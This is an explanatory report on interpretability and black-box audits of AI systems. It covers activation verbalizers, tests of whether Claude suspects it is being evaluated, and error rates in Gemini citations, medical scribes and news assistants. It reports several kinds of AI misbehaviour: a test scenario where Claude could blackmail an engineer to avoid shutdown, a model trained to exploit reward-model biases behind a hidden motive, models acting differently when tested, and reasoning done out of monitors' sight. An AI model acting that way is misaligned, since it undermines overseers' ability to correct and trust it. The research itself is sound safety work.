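An intervention can test whether the thing an explanation describes affects what the model does. In the carrot couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation so that every reference to the rabbit rhyme became a reference to a mouse, with cheese in place of carrots. They ran the original and the edited text through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. This gave a direction Δ, which they added to the target model's activation at the end of the first line:

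new activation = *h* + α × ‖*h*‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the edit. When α was 0.5 or higher, Claude no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers reported that the edit worked in only about half of attempts, and some of the new lines were garbled. Replacing the activation outright with the reconstructed one had no effect on Opus 4.6.

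Text about a mouse might make the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not Claude had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this objection. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the explanations at one position in the prompt to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. Adding the resulting direction made Claude give odd numbers more often than adding a random direction did. The edit changed only the description of the reward, so it couldn't have worked by promoting particular numbers.

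The result is fragile, since small changes to the prompt alter how often Claude gives even numbers, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public service. The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn a sentence about rewards into a change in internal activity that affects behaviour, but this might work even if the verbalizer had invented the sentence, because the reconstructor accepts any text. A stronger test would edit claims known to be false, such as the one about the white jacket, and show that those edits have less effect.

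### Whether a model suspects a test

Developers particularly want to know whether a model realises that it is being tested, because it may behave better when it does. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude can blackmail an engineer who is about to shut it down. In one run, Claude declined without mentioning any suspicion that it was being tested, but the explanations of its activations described the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

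Because no one can directly observe what Claude believed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should make suspicion more or less likely and checked whether the explanations changed accordingly. For each conversation, they took explanations at 50 random positions and counted the conversation as "aware" if a judge model flagged any of them. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

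The measure moved as predicted in all three comparisons:

- It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of those Claude never voiced a suspicion. Among ordinary coding sessions inside Anthropic it was 4%, or two of 50, and both sessions were about designing tests.
- Adding a direction associated with being tested to Claude's activations raised it on all six tests tried, and subtracting the direction lowered it.
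- Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged on all eleven tests tried, although several of the differences were within the range of chance.

According to Anthropic, the explanations showed awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

These percentages are hard to interpret because a single flagged explanation out of 50 is enough to flag a conversation. If the flags were independent, a rate of 0.6% per explanation would flag 26% of conversations. Flags probably cluster in particular conversations, so the rule likely inflates the percentages less than this, but a small rise in false alarms on text that looks like an exam could still account for much of the gap. The comparison with added directions best addresses this concern because it changes Claude's internal activity directly.

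The method also misses cases. In the blackmail test, Claude voiced suspicion more often than the explanations revealed it. The explanations were taken at only fifty positions in a response thousands of tokens long, but even those right next to the voiced suspicion didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects it is being tested.

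In another experiment, an automated auditor had to discover the hidden motive of a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had learned from invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and it exploited those biases. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditors that could read the explanations found the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. This is good evidence that the explanations are useful, but weaker evidence that they describe the activations, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the same model and had learned from the same documents. It might have mentioned the biases from memory, whatever activation it received.

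### What the reward leaves out

The training reward depends only on how well the reconstructor can rebuild the activation, so it doesn't penalize false statements as such. Suppose the verbalizer names the same king whenever the activation comes from a text about Korean history, whether or not the text mentions him. The reconstructor will learn to associate his name with Korean history, so the reconstruction will be accurate and both models will score well, even though the claim will usually be false. False statements related to the text can therefore help reconstruction, which fits the finding that deleting them hurts reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones.

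Later experiments on smaller, openly available models have strengthened this criticism. When the warm start used deliberately false descriptions, further training made the reconstruction almost as good as in a normal run, but nearly all the claims stayed false, though training did remove decorative remarks that were uninformative about the text. The reward therefore favors content that helps reconstruction, whether or not it is true. In another experiment, replacing the names and numbers in the explanations with others damaged the reconstruction about three times as much as rewriting the themes did, even though most of the original details were wrong.

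One proposed fix adds a second term to the verbalizer's reward:

fact score = names and numbers that also appear in the source text / all names and numbers in the explanation

In a trial on one model, the fact score more than tripled and the reconstruction was no worse. The verbalizer could evidently have used true details before, but nothing had rewarded it for doing so. The score requires exact matches, so a correct date written in a different format would not count.

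The fix also works only for claims about the text, because training can't reward true statements about a model's plans without an independent way to check them. It might even make the explanations more misleading. False details such as the white jacket currently give readers a reason to be careful, and if training removes them, a description of the model's motives will look more trustworthy without being more accurate.

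Models trained to answer direct questions about an activation, called activation oracles, make errors of their own. A question such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" suggests to the oracle what to invent. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, simply rewording the question raised or lowered the oracles' scores by about ten percentage points. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass an electronic lock, made up a story about memorable brand names. A verbalizer receives no such hint, so its unprompted mention of the user's Russian background is stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about it.

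### Use in monitoring

Developers have a growing reason to want such tools. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that models may come to do more of their reasoning without writing it out, which would make their chains of thought less useful for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

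Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to serve as a main safeguard. That judgement fits the published results, in which the tools' explanations contained many false claims about the text and left out suspicions that Claude had openly voiced.

The computation required is another obstacle. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation it explains, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical to cover every position in a conversation of more than about 10,000 tokens. Probes need little enough computation to run on every token, so they are better suited to continuous monitoring, but only if someone has decided in advance what to look for and has reliable labels for it. Anthropic reads the autoencoders' explanations for recurring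 themes and looks for independent evidence before trusting them.

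## Audits of systems in public use

Reading a model's activations requires its weights, which most companies don't release. Researchers and regulators can usually only send a commercial system inputs and examine its outputs. In such a black-box audit, the auditor collects the answers, obtains the cited sources independently, and has people or judge models decide whether the sources support the answers.

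Checking whether cited videos support a model's claims measures groundedness but not faithfulness. When a video doesn't support a claim, the auditor also can't tell whether the search picked an irrelevant video or the model misreported a relevant one.

### Videos cited by Gemini

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, put 1,000 medical, 109 economic and 1,000 general questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, asking it to support its claims with YouTube videos. The audit had three steps:

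1. Extract each claim and the video it cites. After the researchers dropped very short claims and claims citing several videos, 11,943 claim-video pairs remained (7,084 medical, 779 economic and 4,080 general).
2. Collect the video's title, description and upload date, and transcribe its speech automatically.
3. Give the claim and these texts to three judge models, which label the claim as supported or choose one of six types of failure.

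Support could come from anywhere in the video's text, whereas MuRGAt accepts only the cited seconds. The three judges agreed on whether the claim was supported for 87.7% of pairs, but one was much stricter than the others. These are the shares of claims that each judge found unsupported, some of them calculated from the audit's figures on error types and agreement:

| Questions | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
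|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 3.8% | 3.7% | 12–15% |
| Economic | 5.5% | 5.1% | 12.2% |
| General | 6.0% | 6.5% | 18.7% |

GPT-5.2 mostly flagged exaggerations. In one example, Gemini wrote that an inherited mutation causes about 40% of cases of retinoblastoma, an eye cancer. The video attributes 40% of cases to a faulty gene but adds that the fault can be inherited or acquired.

For the other two judges, 58% to 82% of the unsupported claims contained precise details, such as a number, date or name, that were missing from the video's text. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello suggest that the model adds these details from memory. Users are unlikely to notice, because an exact figure sounds well researched and checking it means watching the video.

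Gemini 3 Flash labelled only about 0.6% of all claims as outright contradictions, but such labels are not always reliable. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro put the share of autistic people in one subtype at 14%, while the figure in the video is 19%. All three judges rejected the claim, yet none labelled it a contradiction.

Two people labelled 203 of the claims, about half of which Gemini 3 Flash had flagged. The judges agreed with one annotator on 80% to 90% of claims and with the other on 90% to 95%. The second annotator found no unsupported claims among the 50 that Gemini 3 Flash had passed. But 50 claims are too few to rule out that 5% of the claims it passed were unsupported. Gemini 3 Flash passed about 95% of the full set, so misses at that rate would double the number of unsupported claims.

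To find out which claims tend to fail, the researchers fitted a logistic regression for each judge and type of question:

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability that a claim is unsupported, each *x* is a feature of the claim or video, and a negative β means that the feature goes with fewer failures. Three features mattered most consistently:

- **Shared wording.** The share of the claim's noun phrases that appear word for word in the video's text had a β between −1.6 and −3.1. Even at −1.6, a claim with all its noun phrases in the text has about a fifth of the odds of failing that a claim with none has.
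- **Similarity to the transcript.** The similarity in meaning between the claim and the closest passage had a β between −2.1 and −11.6, so a rise of 0.1 on a scale that tops out at 1 lowers the odds by 19% to 69%.
- **Length.** Each extra word in the claim raised the odds by 3% to 9%.

The video's length made no clear difference. Together, the features explained only a small part of the variation, so they would be a poor substitute for checking the claims.

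### What a transcript leaves out

The judges did not watch the videos, so a claim that correctly quotes a figure shown in an on-screen chart but never read aloud counts as unsupported. Such a claim would also have little in common with the transcript, so the method itself may explain part of the link between low transcript similarity and failure.

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello therefore gave Gemini 3 Flash the videos for a sample of pairs, half of them originally labelled supported. The model labelled 62.6% of the 997 pairs it processed as supported, about 125 more than before. If no pairs changed from supported to unsupported, the video supported about a quarter of the claims that had failed on text alone.

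The figure of 125 is a net change, so the true error rate is not necessarily a quarter lower. If 150 claims changed from unsupported to supported and 25 changed the other way, that would be 30% of the unsupported claims in the sample and 5% of the supported ones. But supported claims make up about 95% of the full set, so applying the same percentages there would raise the error rate from 4.7% to about 8%. Correcting the error rate requires the number of changes in each direction. The judge also belongs to the same model family as the system under audit, so the two may misread a video in the same way.

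### Notes of medical consultations

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician is supposed to check. About 40% of British GPs say they have used one, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences*.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations, none with real patients. Recordings of British clinicians with actors made up 57 of them, 45 were simulated American consultations, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Two products heard the audio, while the third received transcripts and wrote two notes for each consultation. Together, the products wrote 565 notes.

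Claude Opus 5 searched each note for errors 12 times and listed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to review. Two judge models compared each of these with the transcript, with instructions to reject any that they could justify rejecting, and a third model settled disagreements. The three models upheld 618 findings, many of them duplicates, in 31.3% of the notes.

Additions made up 29% of the findings, omissions 23% and incorrect statements 33%. Some of the additions could affect treatment. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor relying on that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Notes from two products also recorded physical examinations during telephone consultations.

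Judge models rated 77% of the findings critical, meaning the error could plausibly change treatment or endanger the patient. The earlier steps had already removed many minor errors, so this figure doesn't show that most scribe errors are critical.

Some invented details may be less common in clinics where the scribe can access the patient's record. For example, one note named a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug, where the transcript marks the name as inaudible. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%. The judges also had only the transcript, so they couldn't tell an invented name from a misheard one. In *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human*, an Australian study, raters watched a video of the consultation before assessing the notes.

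The error rate depends heavily on the judges' instructions. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 of the proposed errors again, this time upholding any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. It upheld 79.0%, compared with 9.3% under the strict instructions. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The rate also depends on the model used as judge. GPT-5.5 found errors in 54.8% of the same notes under the strict instructions.

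Two clinicians checked samples of the findings and confirmed 32 out of 33. But the researchers had also mixed in 13 proposed errors that the judge models had rejected, and the clinicians accepted all of them. The clinicians may apply a more lenient standard than the models, or they may tend to agree with whatever someone flags. One of the clinicians was the lead author, whose company sells evaluation tools.

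The study has no notes written by clinicians for comparison. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's own evaluation, which found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same consultations. They do not name the three products, and the paper includes no response from the makers.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reached similar conclusions after reviewing how the province had approved 20 scribe vendors. Each vendor had submitted notes on the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals had assessed the notes.

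Nine of the 20 systems made something up, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that the doctor had found "no masses". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. The vendors produced their notes without supervision, so they could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result.

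The accuracy of the notes counted for only 4% of a vendor's score, while the vendor's presence in Ontario counted for 30%. Supply Ontario, the purchasing agency, did not agree that accuracy, security and bias should count for more in future, but it agreed to set minimum scores.

### Answers about the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, audited four free AI assistants in May and June 2025 for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Each of 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the assistants the same 30 questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and told them to use its material where possible. The broadcasters' journalists rated 2,709 answers.

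| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The EBU–BBC study found a significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers, the figure behind The News International's headline *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. That figure includes answers whose only fault was a missing source or too little context, so the share with invented or distorted content is lower. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers and included outdated facts, such as naming Francis as pope after his death.

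The figures for quotations are a closer measure of how often the assistants invented material. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. These answers made up just under 5% of all answers. Some of these quotations were altered or attributed to the wrong person, while others seem to have been made up. In an answer about a strike by Birmingham's refuse workers, Perplexity attributed statements to the Unite union and the city council that the BBC could not find anywhere.

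The broadcasters judging the answers have an interest in the results, since they want more control over how assistants use their journalism. Asking for a particular broadcaster's material may also have made sourcing errors more likely than in everyday use. The News International reports that Reuters asked the companies for comment, but the audit contains no replies from them.

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%, even though the first test used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still cited the 2025 figures. The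 assistants have changed a lot since 2025, so those figures are a poor guide to current performance.

### Claims, answers and notes

The audits report error rates for different units:

| Audit | Judges | Unit | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's video citations | Three judge models | Claim | 3.7% to 18.7% unsupported |
| Three medical scribes | Judge models, with clinicians checking samples | Note | 31.3% with an error |
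| Ontario's scribe vendors | Medical professionals | Vendor | 45% with invented content |
| News assistants | Journalists | Answer | 20% with a significant accuracy problem |

For the same text, the rate per answer is usually higher than the rate per claim, because one unsupported claim is enough to count against a whole answer. Suppose that each claim has a 5% chance of being unsupported and that errors are independent. As with the steps of a chain of thought, the chances of avoiding an error multiply, so the probability that a ten-claim answer has no errors is

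0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

About 40% of the answers contain at least one unsupported claim. Gemini's video citations had an error rate close to 5%, according to the two lenient judges. GPT-5.2's rate was about 15%, and at that rate 80% of ten-claim answers would contain at least one error. The medical answers had about seven claims each after filtering, so about 24% of them would contain an error at the lenient rate of 3.8%.

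Errors are probably not independent, because one irrelevant video can cause errors in several claims in the same answer. With ten claims per answer, a 5% error rate could affect anywhere from 5% of answers, if every claim in those answers were wrong, to 50%, if no answer had more than one error.

The medical notes give some idea of how much errors cluster in practice. By the lowest estimate, the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. If these had fallen on the 565 notes at random, the share with at least one would be

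1 − (1 − 1/565)²⁶⁵ ≈ 37%

Errors actually affected 31.3% of the notes, which suggests mild clustering. If the findings are grouped another way, there are 352 to 529 distinct errors. That many errors scattered at random would affect 46% to 61% of the notes, so the clustering would be much stronger.

The Ontario figure also needs converting to a rate per note, because each vendor had two notes and failed if either contained something invented. If every note had the same chance *q* of containing an invention, and the two notes were independent, then 1 − (1 − *q*)² = 0.45 and *q* is about 26%.

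Even a very low hallucination rate per sentence can mean a high rate per note. Fox and colleagues cite an evaluation in which 50 doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences in AI-written notes. At that rate, a 30-sentence note has a 36% chance of containing at least one, again assuming independence.

The released data on Gemini's video citations include the question behind each claim. Researchers can therefore group the claims by answer and count how many answers contain an error, without assuming that errors are independent.
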